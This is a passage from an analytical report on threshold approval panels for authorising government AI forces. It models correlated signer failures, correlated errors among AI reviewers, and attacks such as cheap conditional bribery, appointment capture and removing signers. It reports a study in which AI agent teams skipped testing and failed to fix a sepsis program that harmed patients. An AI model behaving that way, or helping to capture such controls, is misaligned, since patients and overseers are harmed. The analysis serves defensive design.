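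Correlation reversed the ranking of two designs. If failures were independent, an eight-of-sixteen system would be unavailable about one-thirtieth as often as a one-of-four system, but with the recorded failures it was unavailable about 100 times as often. One-of-four would be a reckless rule for commanding AI forces, since a single corrupt signer could defeat it. Still, because correlation can reverse a ranking, a designer can't choose a rule by assuming independence and then adjust it slightly for correlation.

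The largest 1% of joint failures had a dominant effect on availability and were also the hardest to predict from past patterns. Nath and colleagues expect most of their findings to hold wherever joint failures are common enough to matter and vary widely in size. Panels of officials may well meet both conditions, because one event can remove a single signer or, as in the Smolensk air crash, most of a country's military leadership.

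### Absences that come together

The same models work for unavailability. With *u* = 0.10 and ρ = 0.1, the beta-binomial changes the probability of a blocked command as follows:

| Rule | Independent | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0.00018 | 0.0056 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.0027 | 0.021 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.026 | 0.065 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 7 of 7 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Under four-of-seven, a government that issues 100 proper commands a year would have about two blocked every year instead of one every three or four years. A shared cause with *g* = 0.1 has a somewhat milder effect, giving a 0.012 probability that a proper command is blocked. With beta-binomial absences, the best threshold in every column of the earlier table of losses stays the same.

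The bottom row shows the opposite effect. A unanimous rule fails if one signer is missing, so it does better when absences bunch together, because everyone is present on more days. Bunching does the most damage for wrongful approval at high thresholds, where assuming independence gives the smallest probabilities, and for blocked commands at low thresholds, where a command is blocked only if most of the signers are absent at once.

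This is why the failed IACR election of 2025 differs from Ronin and Smolensk. One of its three trustees lost part of the decryption key, and no shared cause affected the others. If each trustee had a 10% chance of losing a key, a three-of-three rule would fail 27% of the time with independent losses, but only 10% of the time if the trustees always lost their keys together. Keeping the trustees further apart would therefore not have helped. The problem was that the threshold required all three. Under the two-of-three rule that the association adopted afterwards, the failure rate would be 2.8% with independent losses and 10% if the losses always coincided, so it now matters whether two trustees keep their keys in the same building or rely on the same back-up service.

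## Honest signers who make the same mistake

Plotters may not need to corrupt anyone. In the Bybit theft, honest people approved a transfer because a tampered screen misdescribed it. An official could likewise approve an improper command because they trust its covering note or are too busy to read past it.

The *error probability*, *e*, is the chance that a signer who isn't corrupt approves an improper command anyway, through deception or carelessness. The total chance that a given signer approves it is then

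*w* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *e*,

and *w* replaces *c* in the binomial formula and in Sah's formula for the best threshold. Suppose *e* is 5%, another invented figure. With *c* at 2%, *w* is 6.9%, and wrongful approval under four-of-seven goes from one in 190,000 to one in 1,500. At R = 1,000, the best threshold rises from four to five. Better vetting has a limited effect here, because even if no signer were corrupt, honest mistakes alone would give an A of one in 5,200.

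Signers can also refuse a proper command because they misunderstand it. A designer should add those mistakes to *u*.

These figures apply only if signers make mistakes independently, which is unlikely when they all read the same papers, hear the same briefing and know who has already approved.

### When one person checks another

Nuclear plants often have one operator check another's work, so engineers have had to estimate how often both get it wrong. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, wrote that it would be most unusual for the two people's errors to be independent. They used five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, give the formulas from the handbook's final edition of 1983 (THERP is the name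 of its method). If each person errs 1% of the time when working alone, the results are:

| Dependence | Chance that the second person errs after the first has | With *e* = 0.01 | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *e* | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*e*)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*e*)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + *e*)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The three middle formulas are weighted averages of *e* and 1, with a weight on 1 of 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. If that weight is *a*, the chance that both people err is *e*² + *ae*(1 − *e*). This is the expression for two corrupt signers with *a* in place of ρ, so the three levels correspond to pairwise correlations of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5.

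Dependence also reduces how much each person's care helps. Cutting *e* from 1% to 0.1% makes a double error 100 times rarer if the two people are independent, but only ten times rarer under high dependence.

For longer series, the handbook treats each error as depending only on the step just before it. If four particular signers review improper commands in turn, all four would mistakenly approve one in 100 million under zero dependence, one in 475,000 under low, one in 29,000 under moderate and one in 780 under high. Under high dependence, each signer after the first only about halves the risk.

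Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time and space, or when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. A cabinet committee that approves a command in one meeting would meet all of these conditions.

The weights are guesses. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park tried to estimate them from student operators on a reactor simulator and found weights between 20% and 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two double failures, and the same person performed both actions in each pair, so the estimates are weak evidence about two officials.

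### Whether extra checkers make everyone less careful

The calculations so far assume that *e* stays the same however many people share the job. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials moved quickly to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that more guards could mean less security. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, sets out Sagan's three reasons:

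- **Common-mode error.** An added component can bring down all the others. Extra engines protect an aircraft against engine failure, but each adds a chance of a fire that destroys the plane. Among guards, the equivalent is an insider who helps the attackers.
- **Social shirking.** People put in less effort when they believe that somebody else will do the job.
- **Overcompensation.** Extra protection makes people feel safe, so they take bigger risks.

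All three could affect signers. A corrupt signer can't reach the threshold alone but could mislead the rest by vouching for a forged document. Signers who know that six others will read a command may skim it. And a government that trusts its panel may hand more power to the AI force or drop other safeguards.

Moderate shirking can cancel the benefit of a larger panel. With *w* at 6.9%, moving from four-of-seven to five-of-nine cuts the chance of wrongful approval from one in 1,500 to one in 6,400. But if having two more colleagues makes everyone less careful, and *e* rises from 5% to more than about 7.5%, five-of-nine is worse than four-of-seven was.

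Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that everything depends on how fast people's effort falls. Sagan's example started with a single guard who is 75% effective, and each added guard took 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried multiplying by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does the job, its effectiveness is:

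| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99.5% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% | 99.8% |

Under subtraction, the force collapses at six guards. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently don't think each guard becomes useless once there are more than a handful. But no public data show which curve is right. Shirking would probably hurt an approval panel more than this table suggests, since four signers have to refuse before a four-of-seven rule stops a command.

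Bunn also describes ways that adding guards can improve security. A larger force can have two people present at every critical task, and guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. He proposes collecting data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found that common-mode error could make security fall as guards were added, partly because the capacity to supervise them didn't grow. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation didn't reduce security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a common-mode error. Because the simulation assumes Sagan's hypotheses, it can show what would follow from them but not how strong the mechanisms are in practice.

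### Correlated votes and the jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic reason to expect a large group to correct its members' mistakes. It applies to an odd number of independent voters who each have the same chance, above one half, of being right. The chance that the majority is right then rises with group size and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time in a group of three and 99.9% of the time in a group of nine.

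In 1992, Krishna Ladha proved that a version of the theorem holds for correlated votes if the average correlation is low enough. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different*, state Ladha's result as a minimum for the chance of a correct majority. When all *n* voters are right with probability *p* and every pair has correlation ρ, the minimum is

(*p* − ½)² / [(*p* − ½)² + *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*].

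For nine voters with *p* = 0.9, the lower bound on the probability that a majority is right is 94% if they are independent and 90% if the correlation ρ between their votes is 0.1. As the group grows, this bound approaches 100% for independent voters but stays below 95% when ρ = 0.1.

The true chance can be much higher than this minimum. Arrhenius and Markström imagine a group in which a bare majority of voters is right every time, with every possible bare majority equally likely. This group never makes a mistake, yet the guaranteed minimum falls to zero as the group grows.

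The *opinion-leader* model attributes correlation to a leader who has no vote. Each voter copies the leader's view with probability π and otherwise decides alone. On an approval panel, the leader might be the intelligence chief who briefs the signers. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is ρ = π².

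So the leader can have a lot of influence on the signers even when the correlation is small. Signers who copy the leader 30% of the time have a ρ of only 0.09. Suppose the leader and the signers all have an *e* of 5%, and nobody is corrupt. When the leader wrongly favours an improper command, each signer approves it with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5%, and four or more of the seven approve it 18% of the time. Overall, A is about one in 113, compared with one in 5,200 if the signers ignored the leader.

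A bigger panel can overcome the leader's mistakes only if π is below a limit, which Karge gives as Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is a voter's chance of choosing the right option minus the chance of choosing the wrong one. In this example, Δ = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the limit is 47%. If π is below 47%, most members of a very large panel would refuse an improper command even when the leader favoured it. If π is higher, most would approve it, and adding signers under a majority rule would bring A closer to the leader's error rate of 5%.

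### The effective number of signers

Statisticians often convert correlation into an *effective number*, the number of independent people who would provide as much information as the actual group:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Seven signers with ρ = 0.1 have an effective number of 4.4. Adding signers can't raise it above 1/ρ, which is ten here. Ladha's minimum also contains the inverse of the effective number, as the factor (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

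The formula gives the number of independent people whose share of wrong votes would vary as much as the actual group's does, but a threshold depends on the chance that *m* particular failures happen together. The three models of joint corruption with a ρ of about 0.1 all have an effective number of about 4.4, yet the chance of seven corrupt signers ranges from 0.000006 under the beta-binomial to 0.002 under a single shared cause. Treating the panel as four independent signers would give 0.02⁴, or 0.00000016, which is far too low for any of the three models.

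### AI reviewers that share their errors

A government might try to catch human mistakes by having several AI systems review each command. This works well only if the systems make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli counted the most common label as the right answer.

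On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected fewer than one if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed on an answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%.

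The average correlation was only slightly lower for pairs of models from different developers (0.39) than for pairs from the same developer (about 0.44). Asking the models to reason step by step raised the overall average to 0.46. Human labellers were more independent. Kohli estimates that ten of them were equivalent to 5.8 fully independent labellers on the same items, though they were separate individuals without a shared employer or briefing.

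The effective number gives a poor estimate of joint failure here too, but this time the estimate is too high. The models' average error rate was 32.5%. If they behaved like 2.18 independent models, all of them would be wrong on about 86 items (1,000 × 0.325^2.18), but the actual number was 51. So a designer can't correct the estimate by always assuming that the effective number is too optimistic.

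Many of Kohli's sentence pairs are ambiguous, and the models are older than today's best. But newer models may not be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. They also found that the best voting method depends on whether errors are shared by most judges or concentrated in a smaller group. They recommend using examples with trusted answers to choose the method.

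How a panel splits can hint at whether its members are independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel of independent advisers should have at least two members on each side. With 20 such advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but this kind of split still occurs in 61% of cases. As the panel grows, both a correct majority and a split become almost certain. If each adviser's accuracy is below 80%, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority.

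Disagreement is therefore normal even on a very reliable panel, and a lack of it can be a warning sign. By the same calculation, seven independent reviewers who are each 90% accurate should split five to two or closer in 15% of cases. If they almost never do, they may be copying one another or relying on the same source. Easy cases or unusually accurate reviewers would have the same effect, so a government would have to rule those out before concluding that the reviewers aren't independent.

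### AI teams in which nobody checks the whole

AI agents can also neglect a check because it isn't clearly their job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of AI agents with one manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

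With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Testing a model alone, or testing a team on one task, was therefore a poor guide to how a team would behave on another task.

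The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients and to try to fix it once they noticed. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between the two groups. This fits Sagan's worry about shirking, but the evidence was weaker on the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the difference for only one model.

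Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system didn't close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone.

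These agents were writing software, so the result may not carry over to officials approving commands. If it does, a panel should name one signer to investigate each command in full. But that signer could easily become an opinion leader whom the others copy. The other signers could reduce this risk by recording their own decisions before they learn the investigator's conclusion.

### Seven signers who read one summary

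Some military commanders already make decisions with advice from AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe systems that combine intelligence reports, rank possible targets, estimate civilian harm and propose ways to strike. A person still authorises the strike, but only after the system has framed the choice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could corrupt the system's training data or feed it false inputs, and that people under time pressure tend to trust its output without checking.

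Suppose seven signers all read one AI system's summary of each command. Let *s* be the probability that the summary makes an improper command look proper, and *h* the probability that a signer accepts a false summary without finding the problem another way. This is the partial-shock model again, with deception in place of corruption. If *s* is 1%, the false summary alone produces these chances of wrongful approval:

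| Chance that a signer accepts a false summary (*h*) | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.0048 |
| 50% | 0.0050 | 0.00008 |
| 20% | 0.00033 | 0.00000013 |

When signers nearly always trust the summary, requiring all seven approvals instead of four only halves the risk of wrongful approval, and with *u* at 10% it blocks more than half of all proper commands. Keeping the four-of-seven threshold but getting signers to check for themselves, so that *h* falls from 90% to 20%, makes wrongful approval 30 times rarer. But if the plotters control the AI system, *s* could be close to 1, and every figure in the table would be about 100 times higher.

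Swain and Guttmann use tax returns to illustrate this kind of dependence. A firm that prepares a customer's return can do its own arithmetic, so it can catch the customer's arithmetic mistakes. But it relies completely on the customer's records, so it won't catch errors in records that are false but believable. Likewise, seven signers could reason independently about whether a command is justified and all be wrong because they relied on the same false facts in the summary.

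Using several AI systems helps much less if their errors are correlated. Suppose three systems each write a summary, one for three of the signers and the other two for two signers each. Under four-of-seven, one false summary can't produce enough approvals, but any two can. If each summary has an independent 1% chance of being false and signers always believe what they read, A falls from 0.01 to 0.0003. If the summaries' errors are as correlated as those of Kohli's models, A is at least 0.004.

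A safer arrangement would give at least four of the seven signers information that doesn't pass through any AI system, such as the original order and a call to the officer who would carry it out. A false summary could then mislead at most three signers, one short of the threshold, if the other four read the order and make the call.

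## Attackers who respond to the threshold

The calculations so far treat the probabilities *c* and *u* as fixed properties of the signers. But both depend on *m* and *n*, because plotters can study the rule before they act and spend their money where it helps them most.

### The price of enough signers

Suppose each signer has a price, the smallest bribe for which that signer would approve an improper command. Plotters who know the prices pay the *m* cheapest signers. If the prices on a four-of-seven panel are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 million dollars, capturing the panel costs $12 million. Adding two signers with prices of $3 million and $6 million lowers the cost to $10 million if the threshold stays at four. With a fixed threshold, an extra signer can never raise the cost, because plotters can ignore anyone who asks too much. If the threshold also rises to five, the cost is $15 million.

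If each price is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum *P*, the expected cost is *P* × *m*(*m* + 1)/(2(*n* + 1)). With a maximum of $10 million, the expected cost is $12.5 million for four-of-seven and $4.8 million for four-of-twenty.

No single value of *c* describes such a panel. In the first example, plotters always succeed with $12 million and always fail with $11 million. A higher threshold can therefore deter attempts as well as defeat them, which also lowers the cost ratio R. But the cost of bribes deters plotters only if it exceeds the value of what they would gain, and control of a state is worth far more than the price of a few officials.

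Peru in the 1990s shows how wide that gap can be. Vladimiro Montesinos, President Alberto Fujimori's secret-police chief, bribed politicians, judges and media owners, and kept receipts and videotapes. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change sides and five others to stay in their parties as informants. The politicians' bribes came to less than $300,000 a month, while prosecutors later estimated that the regime had embezzled over $600 million.

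Bribing the television channels cost more than $3 million a month. McMillan and Zoido attribute part of the difference to bargaining power. Montesinos could choose among 69 opposition politicians, so none could demand much, but he needed every widely watched channel because any one of them could expose him. Bribing Congress was like attacking a panel with many spare signers, while bribing television was like attacking one that required unanimous approval. The owners were also richer than the politicians, and television may have mattered more to the regime, so the tenfold gap doesn't measure the effect of the rule alone.

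### Promises that plotters never have to keep

The price model assumes that plotters must pay each accomplice in full. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that they can often capture a committee for almost nothing by promising members large payments only if their votes turn out to be decisive.

Take a two-of-three panel whose members all oppose a command. Each would suffer a loss worth $10 million to them if it went through. The plotter promises each signer $1 for approving, plus $10 million if that approval is decisive, meaning that exactly one of the other two also approved. Each signer then faces these outcomes:

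| What the other two do | Result of approving | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | Command fails, signer gains $1 | Command fails, signer gains nothing |
| One approves | Command passes, the bribe covers the loss and adds $1 | Command fails, signer gains nothing |
| Both approve | Command passes, signer loses $10 million but gains $1 | Command passes, signer loses $10 million |

In every row, a signer is $1 better off approving. So all three approve, nobody's vote is decisive, and the plotter pays $3 for a command that costs the signers $30 million. Agreeing beforehand to refuse doesn't help, because each signer would still do better by breaking the agreement. The offers can stay secret, since approving is better whatever the others have been promised.

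The method works for a panel of any size unless the rule requires unanimity. Under four-of-seven, the plotter would pay $7. Under seven-of-seven, every approval is decisive, so the plotter would have to pay all seven signers in full, about $70 million.

The signers must believe that the plotter could pay if necessary. Under four-of-seven, the plotter's worst case is exactly four approvals, which would cost about $40 million. But the large payments are due only if the command passes, and a plotter who has just seized the treasury may be able to afford them.

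Few officials would betray their country for a dollar. The example assumes that signers care about money and the outcome, but not about whether they took part. Dal Bó then relaxes this assumption and two others, and each change suggests a defence.

**Personal accountability.** Suppose approving an improper command exposes a signer to guilt, disgrace or punishment as bad as losing a sum of money *k*, whether or not the command passes. The plotter must then pay each bribed signer at least *k*, even when nobody's vote is decisive. Capturing the three-member panel costs the lesser of 3*k* and 2 × ($10 million + *k*). Under four-of-seven, bribing five signers ensures that no approval is decisive, so a *k* of $1 million raises the cost from almost nothing to $5 million. The threat of prosecution may add little to *k*, however, because a signer who expects the coup to succeed also expects the plotters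 to control the prosecutors.

**Limits on what payments can depend on.** Plotters cannot reward decisive votes if they can't find out how the signers voted. If they can see only whether the command passed, or can pay each signer only for that signer's own vote, Dal Bó finds that they must fully compensate a bare majority, which would take $40 million under four-of-seven. An AI system could therefore announce only whether a command has passed and keep the individual approvals in a sealed record for investigators. This works only if plotters can't read the record. In Dal Bó's model, secret voting never makes capture cheaper than public voting, but public voting lets the people the members represent identify and remove those who supported a bad proposal.

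**Binding agreements among signers.** Signers could sign a contract that fines anyone who approves a certain kind of command and gives the money to those who refuse. They could also have the right to switch to a unanimous rule after hearing the plotter's offers. If switching takes everyone's consent, the plotter can prevent it by bribing one signer for $10 million. If any one signer can force the switch, the plotter must bribe all seven members of a seven-person panel, for $70 million. But any signer could then also block a proper command alone, by forcing a unanimous vote and refusing to approve.

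### Small bribes for more signers than the threshold

Plotters who can't reward decisive votes may still be able to buy a panel's approval cheaply. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) models a buyer who can pay members only for their own votes. Each member knows how much they would dislike the proposal passing, but the buyer and the other members don't. The buyer wants to be certain of winning even if the members coordinate on the response worst for the buyer.

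In their main example, a proposal needs two votes out of three, and each member's dislike of it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Bribing only two members costs 2, because each might have a dislike of nearly 1 and knows that their vote will be decisive. Bribing all three costs only about 8/9. Suppose members accept whenever their dislike is below some cutoff *v*. The chance that exactly one of the other two accepts is 2*v*(1 − *v*), so a member right at the cutoff expects to lose *v* × 2*v*(1 − *v*) by accepting. This expected loss is largest at *v* = 2/3, where it equals 8/27. A bribe slightly above 8/27 exceeds the expected loss at every cutoff, so all three members accept, and the three bribes total slightly more than 8/9.

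Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that when all bribes are equal, the cheapest plan bribes at least 3*m*/2 − 1 members, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. Under four-of-seven, the buyer bribes at least five members. For large thresholds, the minimum is about 50% more members than the buyer needs. The buyer bribes more members when their feelings could vary more widely, and bribes everyone if the dislikes are spread evenly from zero upwards, as in the example.

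With that spread and a maximum dislike worth $10 million, their formulas give these costs of certain capture:

| Rule | Signers decide at the same time | Signers decide in turn and see earlier votes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | $40.0 million | $40.0 million |
| 4 of 7 | $11.8 million | $17.5 million |
| 4 of 9 | $10.4 million | $15.0 million |
| 5 of 7 | $15.9 million | $23.3 million |
| 6 of 7 | $23.8 million | $35.0 million |
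| 7 of 7 | $70.0 million | $70.0 million |
| 8 of 14 | $16.9 million | $20.0 million |

Adding three signers to a four-of-four panel without raising the threshold cuts the cost of bribing the panel by 70%. Doubling a four-of-seven panel to eight-of-fourteen raises the cost by only 44%, because each member of a larger group is less likely to be decisive and so will accept a smaller bribe. Requiring more approvals from the same seven people raises the cost steadily, with a big jump at unanimity, where every signer is decisive.

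Having signers vote in turn rather than separately makes small panels more expensive to bribe and large ones cheaper. On a large panel, many early voters can accept bribes and count on later ones to refuse. Under a four-of-seven rule, voting in turn raises the plotters' costs by about 50%, but it also lets signers copy one another's honest mistakes. A government more worried about deception than bribery should still have them vote separately.

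The effect of diversity is less clear. An earlier version of the work, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (2019), recommends combining members of varied backgrounds with a demanding threshold. Uncertainty about how strongly members object makes it harder for them to coordinate on refusing, which helps the plotter, but it also makes very stubborn members more likely, which raises the price. The second effect is sure to outweigh the first only if the threshold is high enough. If greater diversity doesn't change how strongly the typical member objects, four is the lowest threshold that meets this condition in a group of seven.

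These costs assume that the plotter makes the offers to members openly. If the offers are private, nobody can trust a claim that the plotter has bribed more signers than necessary. Each accomplice then expects to be decisive, and capturing a four-of-seven panel costs the full $40 million. The American union leader Jimmy Hoffa seems to have understood the value of openness. According to testimony that Louis-Sidois and Musolff describe, Hoffa's associates approached as many jurors as they could at a 1962 trial and kept making offers after one juror had reported them.

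Threats work like bribes. If each signer gives in because they expect the others to, the plotters never have to carry out a threat. The costs in the table are then the resources the plotters need to make their threats believable.

### When a signer reports the plot

The more signers the plotters approach, the more people can expose them. Suppose they approach signers one at a time. Each signer accepts with probability *a*, reports the plot with probability *r*, and otherwise refuses but keeps quiet. A single report ends the plot.

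Quiet refusals only send the plotters on to the next person. Among signers who either accept or report, the fraction who accept is *a*/(*a* + *r*). In a pool so large that the plotters never run out of people to approach, the chance of winning over *m* signers before anyone reports is therefore

(*a*/(*a* + *r*))ᵐ.

With *a* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.4, both invented, this is (1/3)⁴ for a threshold of four, or 0.0123. A panel of seven gives the plotters fewer chances to replace a signer who quietly refuses. They can win their fourth accomplice on the fourth, fifth, sixth or seventh approach, and adding up those cases gives 0.0088. If nobody ever reported, the chance would be 0.033, from the ordinary binomial formula. Here are the results for other thresholds:

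| Rule | Nobody reports | 40% report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.033 | 0.0088 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0047 | 0.0017 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.00037 | 0.00022 |
| 7 of 7 | 0.000013 | 0.000013 |

Reporting helps most when the threshold is low. Under a unanimous rule it makes no difference in this model, because one quiet refusal already stops the plot. At R = 1,000, with *u* still at 10%, six-of-seven has the lowest expected loss in both columns. In the running example, where *c* was only 2%, four-of-seven had the lowest expected loss.

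Reporting also limits the damage from adding signers without raising the threshold. Under a four-of-twenty rule, plotters would succeed 59% of the time if nobody reported but 1.2% if 40% did.

These results assume that someone believes the report and acts on it. If the authorities dismiss half of all reports, the chance of capture under four-of-seven doubles to 0.018. The model also assumes that plotters choose whom to approach at random, but they would do better to approach the signers most likely to accept. If they can identify four signers who would each accept with probability 0.7, their chance of capturing the panel without approaching anyone else is at least 0.24 (0.7⁴).

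McMillan and Zoido ask why the Peruvian judges whom Montesinos left unbribed didn't expose the others. Their answer is that the judges would have struggled to get a hearing from the news media he controlled, which could also have slandered them. In September 2000, an opposition congressman released a tape of Montesinos paying a politician to change sides. Channel N, a small cable station that Montesinos had not bribed, showed it repeatedly. Other channels followed, and the government soon fell. A signer likewise needs somewhere outside the plotters' control to report a plot, and preferably more than one such place.

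Rewards could make reporting more likely. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) describes a scheme in which everyone who holds part of a key pays a deposit. Anyone who reports collusion receives a reward, and everyone else loses their deposit. Each colluder then does best by reporting the others, which makes joining a plot risky.

But plotters can also penalize one another for reporting. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) considers colluders who demand deposits from one another and destroy the money if anybody reports. It proves that no reporting scheme is safe against unlimited penalties, even if reports are anonymous. The paper's best scheme withstands colluders' deposits up to about *t* − 1 times the official ones, where *t* is the number of people who must collude. If four people must collude, official deposits of $1 million each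 could overcome private ones of up to about $3 million. Deposits of either size would probably matter little to a signer whose family the plotters have threatened.

Schemes like these also need proof of collusion. Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej helped design a secret-sharing method that lets a participant in an illegal reconstruction prove that it happened, so the colluders can be punished. A general who is asked over dinner to join a plot has no such proof. But if an accusation alone could suspend a signer, plotters could use false reports to remove honest signers.

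### Choosing the signers instead of bribing them

A leader who can appoint signers may not need to bribe anyone. In 1995, Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, began a judicial "reform" that created provisional judges, whom the government could dismiss. By 1997, 73% of the country's judges were provisional. McMillan and Zoido explain that this made judges easier to pressure, and that three of the five Supreme Court judges could decide a case.

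The power to appoint is a shared cause of corruption. If a leader can dismiss and replace all the signers before submitting an improper command, the leader's own intentions decide the outcome, and neither *m* nor *n* matters. Partial control is also dangerous. Suppose the leader is the plotter and has filled some seats on a four-of-seven panel with loyalists who will approve anything, while each of the other signers still has an independent *c* of 2%:

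| Loyalists on the panel | Chance of wrongful approval | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000053 | 190,000 |
| 1 | 0.00015 | 6,500 |
| 2 | 0.0038 | 260 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 13 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the first three loyalists makes wrongful approval 20 to 30 times more likely. Limiting a president to three of the seven appointments would therefore leave the panel much weaker than it looks, even though three appointees can't reach the threshold of four on their own. Staggered terms only delay the problem. If one seat falls vacant each year and the president fills them all, the president's appointees can reach the threshold after four years.

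Designers should therefore divide appointments among several institutions and prevent any of them from dismissing signers at will. They must also protect the list of signers itself. If an ordinary administrator can change the list or the threshold, plotters will start there. Requiring *m* of the existing signers to approve any change closes that route, but if fewer than *m* signers survive, they can't approve replacements for the dead. An outside body, such as a court, would then have to fill the seats, and plotters would have a reason to capture that body too.

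Control over who handles a case can be as useful as control over appointments. In Peru's lower courts, Montesinos could steer sensitive cases to friendly judges. A government could prevent this by drawing seven signers at random from a larger pool after each command arrives. If plotters have bribed four people in a pool of thirty, the chance that a random panel of seven includes all four is about one in 780. They would need to bribe fifteen to have an even chance of controlling at least four seats. The system would also have to stop them from resubmitting the same command until they got a favourable draw.

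### Removing signers to block every command

An attacker who only wants to stop a government from using its AI forces can block every command by killing, detaining or cutting off *n* − *m* + 1 signers. That means four people under four-of-seven, three under five-of-seven and one under seven-of-seven. An enemy might do this just before an invasion, and plotters with their own soldiers might do it at the start of a coup.

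With a fixed number of signers, a higher threshold makes capture harder but blocking easier. *ETHTID* (2021) describes the same trade-off for a council whose members hold parts of a cryptographic key. To make both attacks harder, a designer has to raise *m* and add at least two signers for each extra approval required.

An attacker who removes too few signers to stop every command can still block many of them, because ordinary absences add to the attack. With *u* at 10%, a four-of-seven panel normally blocks 0.27% of proper commands. If an attacker removes two signers, it blocks 8%. If the attacker removes three, all four remaining signers must be available, and the panel blocks 34%.

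Lowering the threshold when signers disappear could keep the panel working, but it could also help plotters capture it. Suppose a rule requires a majority of the surviving signers. Plotters with two accomplices on a panel of seven could remove four of the loyal members, leaving the accomplices as a majority of the remaining three. Under a fixed threshold of four, the same attack would block every command but could not get an improper one approved.

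## What numbers the models would need for government AI

A government would need estimates of at least eight inputs to replace the invented figures in the running example, and there is little evidence for most of them. The last column of this table gives a rough judgement of how far off each estimate could be.

| Input | Evidence that exists | How well it carries over to a panel | How wrong it could be |
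|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption probability, *c* | Spy cases, removals from nuclear duty, records of bribery and coups | Poorly, because most records count only people who were caught | A factor of 1,000 or more |
| Unavailability probability, *u* | Contact drills, mortality and turnover figures | Well for ordinary absences, badly for an attack | A factor of two after a few dozen drills, far more under attack |
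| How failures cluster | Joint failures of machines, a few famous cases among officials | Poorly | Enough to change A several hundredfold at high thresholds |
| Response window | Military plans and exercises | Well, for the commands that planners foresee | Minutes instead of days, for an unforeseen command |
| Frequency of commands | Logs of proper commands, history of coup attempts | Well for proper commands, poorly for improper ones | A factor of ten or more for improper commands |
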